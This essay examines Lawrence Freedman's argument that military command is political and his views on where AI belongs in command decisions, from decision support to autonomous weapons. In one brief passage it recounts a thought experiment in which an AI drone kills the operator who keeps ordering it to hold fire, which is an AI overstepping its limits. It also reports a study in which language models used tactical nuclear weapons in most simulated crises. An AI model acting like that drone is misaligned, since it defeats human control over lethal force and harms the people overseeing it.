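# Lawrence Freedman on AI and human judgment in military command

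## Why Freedman calls military command political

Lawrence Freedman is a British historian of strategy who argues that military command is political at every level, from the head of government to the officer in the field. He was Professor of War Studies at King's College London from 1982 to 2014, served as official historian of the Falklands campaign and sat on the official inquiry into Britain and the 2003 Iraq War, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He argues this at length in *Command* (2022), whose fifteen case chapters run from the Korean War to Russia's war on Ukraine. He discusses artificial intelligence only briefly, at the end of the book, but has since returned to it in parliamentary evidence, an essay and a book review.

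The debate about AI in command is about how much of a decision an officer should hand over to a machine. A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or proposes options for a human decision-maker. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before the machine carries it out. Freedman's views on all of these depend on what he thinks commanders do, which he worked out from the history of wars.

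### Command and political sensibility

The first page of the book defines a command as an authoritative order "to be obeyed without question". Armed forces need a strong chain of command because their business is "disciplined and purposive violence". The definition Freedman gave The Baltic Sentinel's *Behind the Battle Lines* is more useful here. He described command as the point where strategic judgment has to become decisions and orders.

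Esterhuyse (2023), in *Book Review*, highlights Freedman's distinction between high politics, which includes alliances, border disputes and pressure for ceasefires, and low politics, which includes professional rivalries, personality clashes and fights over scarce resources. A general has to deal with both. An order serves a government's purpose, but it also needs the cooperation of colleagues, allies and subordinates, which rank alone will not secure.

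Freedman calls the skill this demands "political sensibility". He considers it an essential part of an officer's professional competence, because it lets officers understand the setting they operate in and how their own actions change it. He borrows the historian Hew Strachan's description of political officers as able to "negotiate as well as fight", which is quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Command from the Commander's Perspective* (2025). Political sensibility doesn't mean taking sides between parties. Raphael Cohen, one of the reviewers in Dempsey, Cohen and colleagues' *Why a Political Sensibility Is Important to Successful Military Command*, gives the example of General David Petraeus, who in Iraq in 2007 drew on a local anti-al-Qaeda movement while keeping enough support in Congress to continue.

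Many officers would still take "political" as an insult. American soldiers call an officer they see as political a "Massengale", after the scheming careerist in Anton Myrer's novel *Once an Eagle*. Freedman reports that fellow officers used the name for General Wesley Clark, who led NATO's Kosovo campaign in 1999. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, had the opposite reputation, but Freedman thinks his lack of political sensibility was "a major handicap".

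### Huntington's model and Freedman's alternative

The distaste has an intellectual history. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed a bargain between politicians and officers that he called objective control. Politicians decide when and why to use force, while officers plan and run the operations without interference and, in return, stay out of politics. Huntington thought this would secure both civilian control and military effectiveness.

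The model, as Risa Brooks describes it in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), assumes that military and political activity can be clearly separated. It treats advice as a transaction in which civilians provide objectives and officers provide options, and it requires officers to keep politics out of their conduct and even their analysis. Brooks grants that the resulting norms have served the American military well in some respects, including nonpartisanship and tactical skill. To illustrate the drawbacks, she cites the 2009 review of strategy in Afghanistan, when General Stanley McChrystal pressed for a large troop increase. Ten years later, McChrystal said the war was the civilian leadership's responsibility and that he, as a "technician", had needed the troops for his operational objectives. On that view, it was not his job to judge whether those objectives made political sense.

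Freedman's alternative, set out in his lecture *Strategy and Command in an Age of Extreme Uncertainty* (2021), is that civilians need military advice on the objectives themselves, and officers must accept that civilians will have views on how to achieve them. He gave his reasons to Aspects of History's *Politics & War*. Politicians cannot tell which objectives make sense until somebody tells them what is achievable, and officers "can't really grumble" about politicians looking over their shoulder when the politicians must answer for a failure. Like Huntington, he thinks the best arrangements have clear and distinct civilian and military competencies, but he rejects the lack of discussion between the two sides. Nash, in *Book Review*, takes the book's lesson to be that they "must engage constantly with each other".

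Operational details can have political consequences, as shown by a scene from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that Reynolds retells from the book in *What politicians get wrong about war*. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, asked Admiral George Anderson how the navy would stop a Soviet ship bound for Cuba. Anderson said it would fire a shot across the bow, then one through the rudder. McNamara, by his own later account, replied that the navy would not fire without his authority, because the purpose was to send a political message, not to start a war. Anderson told him to stay out of it. Firing through a ship's rudder is a technical naval matter, but that week it could have started a nuclear exchange.

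### MacArthur's advance to the Yalu

The first case in the book is General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea in 1950. By October he had routed the North Korean army and was driving north towards the Yalu River, the border with China. The American government wanted a victory in Korea without a wider war, so on 27 September the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had told him that "as a matter of policy" only Korean ground troops should operate along the Manchurian border.

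On 24 October MacArthur ordered his commanders forward at full speed with every force they had. Korean War Online's *Signs of Victory* recounts the exchange that followed, drawing on the US Army's official history. The Joint Chiefs wrote that he "undoubtedly had sound reasons" but that they would like to hear them. MacArthur answered that his South Korean units were too weak for the job, that "a matter of policy" was not a prohibition, and that the Secretary of Defense had told him to feel "unhampered" north of the 38th parallel. He added that he had covered the whole subject with President Truman at their conference on Wake Island, though nobody else who attended recorded any mention of it. After his reply, the Joint Chiefs let the order stand.

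Raphael Cohen's summary is that MacArthur disobeyed orders and so "ultimately" sparked Chinese intervention, but Chinese troops had begun entering Korea before MacArthur issued his order. Some 80,000 crossed between 14 October and 1 November, according to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*. MacArthur's fault lay more in refusing to consider the risk of Chinese intervention. On 20 October his staff issued a plan for sending troops home that assumed China would stay out. The same day, his headquarters' intelligence summary carried what it called a "reliable report" of 400,000 Chinese soldiers near the crossings, on alert to enter Korea. In early November the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned him that bombing the Yalu bridges might "enlarge the area of conflict" to a very dangerous degree. He launched a new offensive on 24 November, and strong Chinese forces struck his army the following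 night.

Freedman blames MacArthur's hubris, saying he "trusted his own judgement and didn't test it against anybody else's". But MacArthur's superiors were also at fault. They had a political aim and a written instruction that protected it, yet when they saw MacArthur disregard the instruction, they asked only one polite question. Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951, and Freedman doubts that Truman would have got away with it if the Joint Chiefs hadn't been fed up with the general too.

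### The Falklands from London and from the beachhead

The Falklands War is a more instructive case than MacArthur's because nobody in the British chain of command behaved as he did. Argentina seized the islands in April 1982, and Britain sent a task force 8,000 miles to retake them. Freedman writes that the campaign shows how far commanders' perspectives are limited by their experience and background, and by "their most pressing concerns at any moment". The evidence is unusually good because many of the main participants appeared together twenty years later and disagreed with each other. Dorman, Kandiah and Staerck (2005) published the transcript in *The Falklands War*.

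One example is the order to attack Goose Green, an Argentine position to one side of the route from the landing beaches to the capital, Stanley. Lord Bramall, then head of the army, recalled that the chiefs in London dreaded the Antarctic winter and a United Nations ceasefire that would leave British troops stuck halfway across the island. London had satellite intelligence that nothing stood in front of the landing force, and thought it should get moving. Brigadier Julian Thompson, who commanded on the ground, already knew from his own patrols that the way was clear, but he was short of transport. Moving one battery of guns with its ammunition took 60 to 70 helicopter loads, and an attack on the supply ship *Atlantic Conveyor* had just left him with only one heavy-lift Chinook.

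Thompson wanted to screen Goose Green and press on towards Stanley, but he obeyed a direct, unexplained order to attack. In 2002 he said the order had been right and that his own mistake was to send too few troops. He also regretted arguing over the satellite link without realising that his superiors were under as much strain as he was. He needed London's knowledge of the diplomatic time pressure, and London needed to know what he knew about the helicopters.

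The commanders' backgrounds widened the gap. Wavell Room's *Falklands 40* points out that the task force commander, Admiral Fieldhouse, and the commander of the carrier group, Rear Admiral Woodward, were both submariners, but the campaign depended on an amphibious landing. Radio links between the commanders were also poor. At the seminar, the participants disagreed about what the landing had been for. Air Marshal Curtiss insisted that nobody had discussed anything except taking Stanley, while Commodore Clapp, who put the troops ashore, remembered messages about holding a beachhead "with a view to a political outcome". Freedman, who had read the files, told them that the documents covered a series of alternatives.

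Major-General Jeremy Moore, who took over the land campaign from Thompson, gave a small but clear example of political sensibility. He added a paragraph in ordinary prose to his daily signal for readers outside the military chain who might not follow the military style of the rest.

### Judgment at the top

Generals and politicians engage constantly, which produces a great deal of advice that someone has to judge. Freedman discussed this with Schneider in *Lawrence Freedman on Strategy*, a 2023 interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk. He said that in late 1961 President Kennedy was the most dovish member of his own administration on Vietnam, because he was confident enough in his own judgment to challenge his advisers' assumptions. Lyndon Johnson inherited those advisers and did not trust his own judgment over theirs. In Freedman's reading, Johnson was never much convinced by the case for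 bombing or ground troops, but saw no way to avoid them once his advisers recommended them.

Johnson understood domestic politics well and concluded that "losing" Vietnam would bring him nothing but trouble. Everyday political skill is therefore different from political judgment, and can even work against it. Confidence is not enough either, since MacArthur had plenty and used it to avoid having his assumptions questioned, whereas Kennedy used his to question other people's. The comparison between the two presidents is a little unfair to Johnson, who faced his decision later and in a worse war, and Freedman says that leaders with the confidence to weigh advice as Kennedy did are "quite rare". He thinks Margaret Thatcher, who knew little about war in 1982 and sat among men who had fought in one, was probably too ready at times to accept what they told her.

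Leaders can only consider the information that reaches them, and Freedman observes that the people around a well-established leader tend to be wary of challenging him, even when they are not outright sycophants. In a dictatorship this wariness spreads down the whole chain of command. Iraqi junior officers under Saddam Hussein feared to act without specific authorisation, so "every issue, however minor, was passed back up". They had reason to be afraid, since Saddam had three hundred commanders executed in 1982 alone, as Overy notes in *Age of the iPad General*. Freedman concludes that closed systems, "in which subordinates dare not ask awkward questions", will suffer in the field. He thinks democracies also make bad decisions but are better at recognising them and learning.

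The advantage Freedman claims for open societies holds better for battlefields than for regimes. As Reynolds points out, Saddam survived a defeat in 1991 that would have removed most Western leaders from power, because he controlled the story of the war at home. People in democracies don't always ask awkward questions either. Freedman describes American units in recent air campaigns that assessed their own strikes, undercounted the civilian dead and learned nothing. When an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the most senior American officer called the strike "righteous", and reporters had to establish who had died. Open societies have the advantage only where somebody outside the chain of command is free to check and does so.

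### Cases without a theory

Reviewers have mostly admired the book but criticized its argument, structure and choice of cases. Jason Dempsey writes that it offers no explicit theory of warfare, and Raphael Cohen writes that it lacks a single thesis beyond the observation that command is political. Reynolds finds the order of the cases hard to follow and some of them too detailed. Esterhuyse thinks they lean towards the major powers and that Freedman should have separated Cold War conflicts from later ones more deliberately. Freedman acknowledges that, although he wanted variety, he ultimately chose conflicts that interested him and for which he could find good sources during lockdown.

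That Freedman picked his stories for their interest matters little for his case against Huntington. If the claim is that soldiers and politicians can work in separate spheres, a run of wars in which they could not is a fair reply. Reynolds makes a related point when he says that the messy detail belies "simple political science formulations". It is harder to establish from such stories that argument between the two sides leads to better decisions, and Freedman states this claim cautiously. He "tends to assume" that challenge and criticism improve decisions, "if there's time for it", and he adds that even the best structures can produce terrible decisions.

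He has also never broken political judgment down into parts. The following list is a reconstruction from his cases and his comments on them:

- keeping hold of what the operation is for, and noticing when a military success has stopped serving it;
- estimating how enemies, allies and the public at home will read an action, including one that looks purely technical;
- knowing what one cannot see from one's own post, and telling people elsewhere what they cannot see from theirs;
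- questioning expert advice without exempting one's own opinion;
- making it safe for subordinates to bring bad news;
- answering for the result, which Freedman says can make a decision "very lonely" for politicians and commanders alike.

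## What AI can tell a commander and what it cannot decide

Freedman gives AI only a small part of the last chapter of *Command*. Susan Bryant, a retired army colonel who reviewed the book with Dempsey and colleagues, notes that Freedman raises the possibility that "non-human logic" will transform command (p. 505) but leaves open how. He is more definite that commanders have had to share authority with "empowered subordinates" as campaigns have grown more complex, and Bryant reads him as expecting more of this as technology improves. Raphael Cohen thinks AI might tempt commanders to control more by giving them a better view of the battlefield, or force them to leave more to machines by making war faster. He notes that Freedman gives no definitive answer.

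He became more specific in May 2023, when he gave evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023).

### The rule about narrow problems

Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces, suggested to Freedman that a commander could let a machine act if testing had shown the limits of what it might do. Freedman agreed and offered a "general rule": the more narrowly people frame a problem, the more likely they are to stay in control. AI "can deal with narrow problems where there is a lot of information". It may mislead its users when the information is unreliable, and it gets more confusing the more they ask of it. Freedman's best example of a suitable problem was air defence. To illustrate an unsuitable one, he said people might trust driverless cars on a motorway "but not in the middle of London".

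He made much the same point a month later in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (2023), adding that gaps or corruption in a database will spoil the output. He wrote that he had "no specialist expertise on the technology", so it makes sense to treat the rule as a historian's rough guide.

Freedman says more clearly that political decisions are beyond machines in his foreword to Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie's *Human, Machine, War* (2025), where he writes that machines "can tell you how to fight wars but not why". They can describe a route to victory but cannot decide what would count as victory, or what to concede in a negotiation if victory is out of reach.

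Freedman never sets these remarks out as a single argument. The following is a reconstruction:

1. AI does well on a narrow problem with plentiful, reliable data.
2. It does worse as the problem widens or the data thins out.
3. Its users often cannot see how it weighed the factors, so they struggle to tell when it has gone wrong.
4. It may discard an odd detail that a curious person would have followed up.
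5. Political choices in war are wide, short of reliable data and contested by an opponent.
6. So AI can inform those choices, but people should make them.

The first four points come from the Lords evidence, but the fifth has to be pieced together from several of Freedman's statements. He told the peers that war is a duel between two wills, each of which resists and adapts. In the foreword he writes that many military problems involve setting priorities among scarce resources and depend on unreliable networks, and that the political context can make future combat impossible to model. He doesn't say outright that political choices suffer from a shortage of data, but it is a fair inference.

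The argument has a gap before its conclusion. If AI handles political choices badly, that is a reason to keep it away from them for now, but the reason will weaken as AI improves. The line about "how" and "why" is a different kind of claim. Even with better forecasts of what each option will bring, a government still has to decide what it wants from a war.

The driverless car has turned out to be a poor example, because driverless taxis now carry passengers through the middle of San Francisco. Their makers succeeded partly by collecting huge amounts of data about city driving, which suggests that the shortage of data was a bigger obstacle than the breadth of the problem. Armies will find this harder to copy, because they have few wars to learn from and their enemies deliberately change their behaviour. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) argues that commercial AI benefits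 from institutional conditions that war may not provide. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) lists some reasons governments often lack the data they need to avoid a surprise, including corrupted data, secrecy rules and spoofing by an adversary's AI.

Brenner expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting, but insists that nobody can rely on it for judgment. Yet estimating how an enemy or an ally will react is a large part of what Freedman means by political judgment, and AI can apparently help with that.

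### Choosing targets in Kosovo

Freedman illustrates how AI could support human decisions with the "endless arguments" over targets during NATO's 1999 bombing campaign in the Kosovo war. Some of the arguments were political, about how far the alliance could go and what was appropriate. Others were about intelligence on how things had changed over time, and there was also international humanitarian law to consider. He told the committee that in such a case AI "can give you the material very quickly" without having to make the decision.

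Suppose the target is a bridge. A decision-support system could assemble recent images of it, estimate how much military traffic crosses it, map the homes nearby and find the relevant law, work that would once have taken a staff many hours. The system could also estimate how allied governments would react to the strike. Someone would still have to decide whether destroying the bridge was worth a quarrel with allies.

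An AI system can make part of a commander's decision while appearing only to inform it. Humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, but no database specifies how much harm a given advantage justifies. A system that marks a bridge as a lawful target has either applied someone's judgment about this or made no such assessment, and the person who receives the target file may not know which.

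Having machines handle "how" while people handle "why" is also in some tension with Freedman's case against Huntington, because the machine takes the place of Huntington's officer. By Freedman's reasoning, people would then have to question the machine's options as persistently as a good defence secretary questions an admiral's, which he thinks is difficult for several reasons.

### How useful advice can mislead

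Freedman told the committee that when older computer systems produced rubbish, people could usually trace it to the rubbish that had gone in. Now they may get an answer without knowing "the weighting that has been given to particular factors". He compared this with software that rules on social security claims. An official who doesn't know how well the system reflects the benefit rules can't be sure of the result, but it is all the official has. Freedman also worried that a system may discard a slight anomaly as an outlier or let it distort the whole answer, whereas a person may be curious about it.

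Human advisers have these faults too. MacArthur would have benefited from software that flagged the contradiction between his intelligence summary and his plan for sending troops home. A commander can ask a human adviser to explain a recommendation, and can now ask a language model as well. The model's explanation may be fluent but may not describe what produced the recommendation, and the same is sometimes true of a general's explanation.

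An enemy can make all of this worse. Freedman described politicians under pressure making a deliberate decision based on planted false information, and said that fakes have become very credible. An enemy can also jam the terminals that feed the system, leaving it without data. But Freedman also said that commanders today are far better informed than their predecessors, who were often "completely in the dark" and more exposed to rumour.

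His other worry was that reliable systems can cause bigger accidents because people trust them. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In his foreword for Wright and colleagues, he illustrates it with satellite navigation. Early systems sent drivers into rivers, so experienced drivers stuck to the routes they knew. As the systems improved, people stopped buying road maps, and they are now more helpless than before when the system fails. Such failures are usually accidental in civilian life, but in war the enemy may cause them deliberately.

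A more reliable system can do less harm overall even if each of its failures does more. If it fails a hundred times less often and each failure does ten times as much harm, its users are better off. This may not hold if an enemy can choose when the system fails, because an enemy who knows what it gets wrong will wait to exploit that weakness until a failure would do the most harm.

A fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine shows how trust in an AI system on one question can carry over to another. A system that has earned its users' trust reports, with 98.7% confidence, a swarm of hostile drones in NATO airspace over the Baltics and recommends lethal fire. The officer in charge worries about starting a wider war and asks for a ground unit to check first. Even if the figure is right about the drones, she still has to judge whether shooting them down is worth the risk.

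Freedman's remedy is education. He told the committee about a discussion at King's College London on students who use ChatGPT to write essays. Teachers could let students write a first draft with it instead of banning it, then go through the draft together to find what was unreliable or missing. He wanted people to become "literate about what the technology can and cannot do", and thought this more realistic than calling for AI development to stop.

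The exercise suits essays because a teacher has time and can look things up, but a commander may have a few minutes and no independent way of checking. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, argues that asking whether a system is reliable works reasonably well when it classifies objects or summarises reports. The question works less well when the system proposes plans or predicts what an enemy will do, because there may be no answer to check against until the battle is over. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, another War College publication, puts more of the burden on designers, who should build systems that show how uncertain their outputs are and encourage users to question them. Freedman's literate user would have a much better chance of judging the output of such a system.

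### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay reached a similar position from economics. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the information available. Judgment means deciding what is valuable, or in their terms specifying the payoffs. When the price of bread falls, people also buy more butter, because they use the two together. In the same way, they argue, machine learning makes prediction easier and so makes the human judgment used with it more valuable. They developed this thesis further in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

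Freedman tends to run together the width of a problem and the shortage of data. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat the data and the difficulty of the judgment as separate matters, which gives them four kinds of task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

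Sparse data with a clear goal may be the most dangerous combination, because the goal looks simple enough to hand over. A machine with firm instructions and poor information can fire on civilians or friendly troops. Clear goals can also be wrong. In his June 2023 essay, Freedman recounts a thought experiment, widely reported as a real simulation, in which an AI drone sent to destroy an air defence system killed the operator who kept telling it to hold fire. It shows what can happen when people specify an objective but forget to specify the limits.

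Goldfarb and Lindsay go further than Freedman in predicting how an enemy will respond to AI. If AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. Since an AI-enabled force depends on human judgment, the adversary also has reason to attack that judgment through disinformation, subversion and efforts to split alliances. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars to become longer and less decisive. They also expect junior soldiers to exercise more judgment, because they will have to assess a system's predictions, and the data behind them, in light of local politics.

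Their conclusion depends a good deal on their definitions. If judgment means deciding what matters, then almost by definition a prediction machine doesn't do it. But a model trained on a government's records can predict what a minister would want in a new situation, and may often be right, which turns some judgment into prediction. The model would still lack the minister's authority and duty to answer for the result. That supports Freedman's conclusion better than any claim about what machines can't work out.

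### Reasoning from an odd detail

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, two scholars of international relations, hold a more radical version of Freedman's worry about the discarded anomaly. They think the problem is the kind of reasoning that AI uses. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), they argue that war demands abduction, which means reasoning from incomplete evidence to the explanation that best accounts for it. Machine learning relies on induction, which means generalising from past cases. They hold that neither can replace the other, in tactics or in strategy, so more data and computing power won't help. Freedman doesn't go nearly so far, and told the Lords that trouble with anomalies eases as systems become more sophisticated.

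The Chinese troops of October 1950 illustrate Hunter and Bowen's point. The People's Republic was a year old and had never fought the United States, so past cases offered little guidance. An intelligence officer had to ask what would explain such a large force standing ready at the river crossings. Hunter and Bowen also cite an example from Goldfarb and Lindsay of how brittle training on past cases can be. In 2020 an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, but a simpler threat fooled it because it had adapted to complicated ones. A dogfight is about as narrow as military problems get, so this also counts against Freedman's rule, because AI may still be unsafe on a narrow problem with plenty of data if an opponent can do something the data doesn't cover.

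The argument is weak as a claim about a permanent limit on AI, though, because how a system learned doesn't determine what it can do afterwards. Programmers now routinely give a language model a program that fails for no obvious reason, and the model does what is in practice abduction, suggesting a cause, testing it and trying another if the first was wrong. Hunter and Bowen also dismissed general AI as science fiction and said no known research programme could lead to it, but few people would put it so flatly now. A more modest version of their point still holds, because a programmer can run the program again to check an explanation, while a commander who guesses at an enemy's intentions may only find out whether the guess was right by acting on it.

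### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI on planning in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the first, in April, serving personnel worked with companies and military software developers for two weeks in Las Vegas to build programs that would speed up decisions in fast-moving battles, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. In the second, machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people working without them, Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (2025). The US Department of War said the software, developed in only two weeks, was as accurate as people.

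In the third experiment, held in Las Vegas in September according to the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, people and AI systems had to produce whole courses of action that accounted for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. The systems produced plans in under a minute, and the best of them reached 97% for viability and tactical validity, according to the US Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options passed.

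The Air Force was reporting on its own programme, and it compared the best machines with typical people, but the gap is still large. It weakens the claim that AI does worse as problems get broader, at least from a single calculation up to a complex battle plan. Goldfarb and Lindsay had put planning among the tasks where people and machines would need each other, but here the best machines did better than people at producing options. The results don't apply to political choices, because a plan counted as viable if it would work, whether or not a government would want it. Admiral Anderson's proposal to put a shot through the rudder of a Soviet ship, for example, would probably have counted as viable.

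The second experiment also gives some support to Freedman's worry about trusted systems. The Department of War reported that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one fault was apparently making about a fifth of the recommendations invalid. Unlike a tired planner, whose mistakes vary from day to day, faulty software repeats the same mistake until somebody notices.

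AI can also produce more options than a commander can read. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A program will have to rank them, using rules about how much risk to accept and how much weight to give an aircraft or a civilian life. Whoever writes those rules will have made much of the commander's decision in advance.

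## Speed and the decisions that may be left to machines

Some military decisions have to be made too quickly for a person to consider the options, and Freedman accepts that machines should make some of these. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that automatic systems already make defensive decisions when there are only seconds to respond. But he said that a commander who decides "what to attack and why" is taking the initiative, and that in such cases "you absolutely have to keep humans in the loop".

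### From Uxbridge to Iron Dome

Freedman explained the defensive side by comparing two air defence systems. During the Battle of Britain in 1940, the RAF relied on a system named after Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command. Radar stations and human observers sent reports to Uxbridge, on the edge of London, where staff combined them and moved markers around a table. They had to work out where the German raids were heading, which ones mattered most and which fighters could meet them.

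Freedman said Israel's Iron Dome is "doing exactly the same thing". It calculates where each incoming missile will land, ignores those that will fall harmlessly and assigns interceptors to the rest in order of priority. It has only seconds, so nobody can make the individual choices. He thinks people accept this because the system is defensive and a human decision would come too late.

The comparison holds because people have already made the political choices. Israeli officials decide which places to protect, and the machine sorts the incoming rockets. But in 1940 a pilot sent up to meet a raid could hold fire if he saw that the aircraft were friendly, a safeguard that Iron Dome lacks.

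### The missile off Kuwait

Freedman also told the peers about a Royal Navy officer in the 1991 Gulf War who had to decide whether an object heading for an American ship was a missile or a civilian airliner. He correctly judged it to be a missile, but nobody could work out how he knew until analysts saw that the radar trace began at the shore, whereas an aircraft would have come from further away.

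Connors tells the story differently in *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions*, drawing on Klein's study of the case. The officer was Michael Riley of HMS Gloucester, and the blip looked like those of American warplanes returning to their carrier. The missile was flying lower than the jets, so it took longer to emerge from the radar clutter over land, and its trace began further out to sea. This made it seem faster. Riley said he had judged by its speed, though he did not have time to measure it.

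HMS Gloucester fired two missiles less than 50 seconds after its radar detected the target, a Royal Navy commander told reporters, according to an Associated Press report quoted by the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. The American battleship Missouri had already used flares and chaff to confuse the incoming missile, which crossed close behind the battleship before Gloucester shot it down, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*.

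Freedman concluded that "all that could be worked out", so new technology should help with such decisions. He is probably right, since the clue was in the radar data and a computer could have found it well within 50 seconds. But its designers would have needed to know that the start of a trace mattered, or to train it on enough recorded flights for it to learn this. Riley noticed one blip behaving oddly because he had watched so many American jets come home. Freedman fears that a machine may discard this kind of anomaly.

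Even a purely defensive decision can kill the wrong people. If the blip had been an American jet, Riley would have killed its crew.

### Houghton's tested limits

Lord Houghton was more precise about when a commander may accept that risk. He divided the use of a weapon into three steps (inform, decide and act) and said AI could carry out any of them, or link them all. How much a person should do depends on the time available, how easily the system can tell targets from civilians, and whether the likely harm is proportionate and lawful. A warship defending itself against an air attack might automate all three steps.

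Houghton said a commander can never delegate legal or moral responsibility to a machine, but can exercise judgment in "permitting automaticity". This takes a lot of training, because the right permissions change with the circumstances. The commander also needs to know the weapon's "envelope of lethality", the full range of harm it might do, and testing has to establish this beforehand.

Freedman agreed that this was fair, saying, "In war, things go wrong." He said that systems people thought were wonderful break down, and that weapons land in the wrong place and cause terrible damage. He then gave his rule about keeping problems narrow.

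Houghton's argument is sound but incomplete, because the harm a weapon might do also depends on where its users switch it on. A system that shot at every fast object coming from the Kuwaiti coast might have passed all its tests on an empty range and then destroyed American jets. The commander therefore has to know who else is in the area and withdraw permission when that changes.

### Where defence ends

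Suppose a drone spots a missile launcher that seems about to fire. Destroying it would protect the people the missile is aimed at, and there may be only minutes to act. But no missile has been fired yet, so somebody has to judge what the launcher's crew intends, whether the launcher is a decoy and who lives nearby. A mistake could start a war that nobody chose. By Freedman's test, destroying the launcher would be an attack because the commander would be taking the initiative, even though the motive is defensive and time is short.

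International law doesn't settle the matter, because a country acting in self-defence may bomb its attacker's bases. When Lord Mitchell asked whether the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter would permit fully autonomous weapons, Freedman said the article made no difference to how a state defends itself.

The line is easier to defend if it depends on three conditions: a threat is already on its way, a human decision would come too late, and stopping the threat is unlikely to hurt anyone else. Iron Dome usually meets all three, but the strike on the launcher does not meet the first and may not meet the third.

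Freedman also predicted that people would not allow machines to take offensive decisions on their own. When a peer asked whether any drone in Ukraine had identified a target and then attacked it by itself, he answered that it "just does not happen". John Arquilla, an American defence analyst, reports in a Noema essay of August 2026 that Ukrainian operators now often guide several drones into the battle area and identify targets, then let AI take over for the final strike. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, he welcomes this, partly because a drone that needs no radio link is harder to jam. These strikes are closer to what the peer asked about, but a person still chooses the target, so the machine does not take the whole decision on its own.

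Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* panel that the American directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit them. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and two senior reviews, one before a system is designed and one before troops receive it.

### Two kinds of escalation

The Bishop of Coventry noticed a tension in Freedman's evidence, because Freedman had said that air defence left no room for people and then assured the committee that AI would support human decisions. The bishop asked about warnings that speed could cause escalation. Freedman replied that "escalation" has two meanings.

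The term "escalation" originally described a tragedy, in which people step onto an escalator and cannot get off. Later, strategists treated it as something leaders could control. In the 1960s Herman Kahn devised a ladder of 44 rungs, with nuclear weapons appearing about a third of the way up. Leaders could decide which rung to climb to and when. A government may choose to escalate because it is losing and thinks it might win at a higher level. Freedman doesn't think this is always bad. Ukraine escalated from preparing Molotov cocktails to acquiring long-range weapons as a way of staying in the war.

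Speed mainly increases the risk of unintended escalation. If commanders don't understand why their own system fired, they may be unable to explain it to the enemy before the enemy fires back. Two automatic systems could each classify the other's response as a new attack and exchange fire before anyone on either side decided to.

The credible fakes that worry Freedman can also distort a deliberate choice to escalate, even with a human in the loop. He pointed out that reports of atrocities take a while to check and that some turn out to be true. Faster decisions make deception more dangerous because they leave less time for checking.

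Giving machines longer to think might not help. Arquilla cites a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 took part in 21 simulated crises. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of them. Arquilla argues that this is because AI has no moral abhorrence of nuclear war. The models may also have treated the exercise as a game, so the study is weak evidence of what they would do in a real crisis, but it gives little reason to trust them in one.

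### The decisive first blow

More broadly, Freedman warned the peers against expecting speed to deliver a "decisive first blow", a surprise attack that solves every problem. He traced the idea to the nineteenth century, when people thought that winning a quick battle would let them dictate the political settlement. New technology keeps reviving it. In stories from the 1870s about an invasion of Britain, the attackers began by cutting the telegraph line. More recently, people feared an "electronic Pearl Harbour". Freedman calls war a duel because the other side resists. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it attempted a major cyberattack, which failed because the defenders knew it was coming and had prepared.

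The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days before a ceasefire on 8 April. Two weeks into the war, Freedman observed in *The Split-Screen War* (2026) that the attackers could hit targets at will but had not brought down the regime, partly because they had no presence on the ground. Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). Shanahan said Iran knew it would lose a conventional fight, so it waged an economic war with cheap drones that, as far as anyone could tell, had no AI.

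In *Iran and the Forever War Trap* (May 2026), Freedman calls the American mistake the "short-war fallacy". American planners aim to disorient an enemy by striking many targets very quickly. He writes that AI has "supercharged this approach", but that the emphasis on speed and destruction has obscured the question of how to achieve the desired political results. Iran had succession plans for its leaders and forces ready to suppress an uprising, and it turned off the internet. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Freedman thought this was enough for a military draw.

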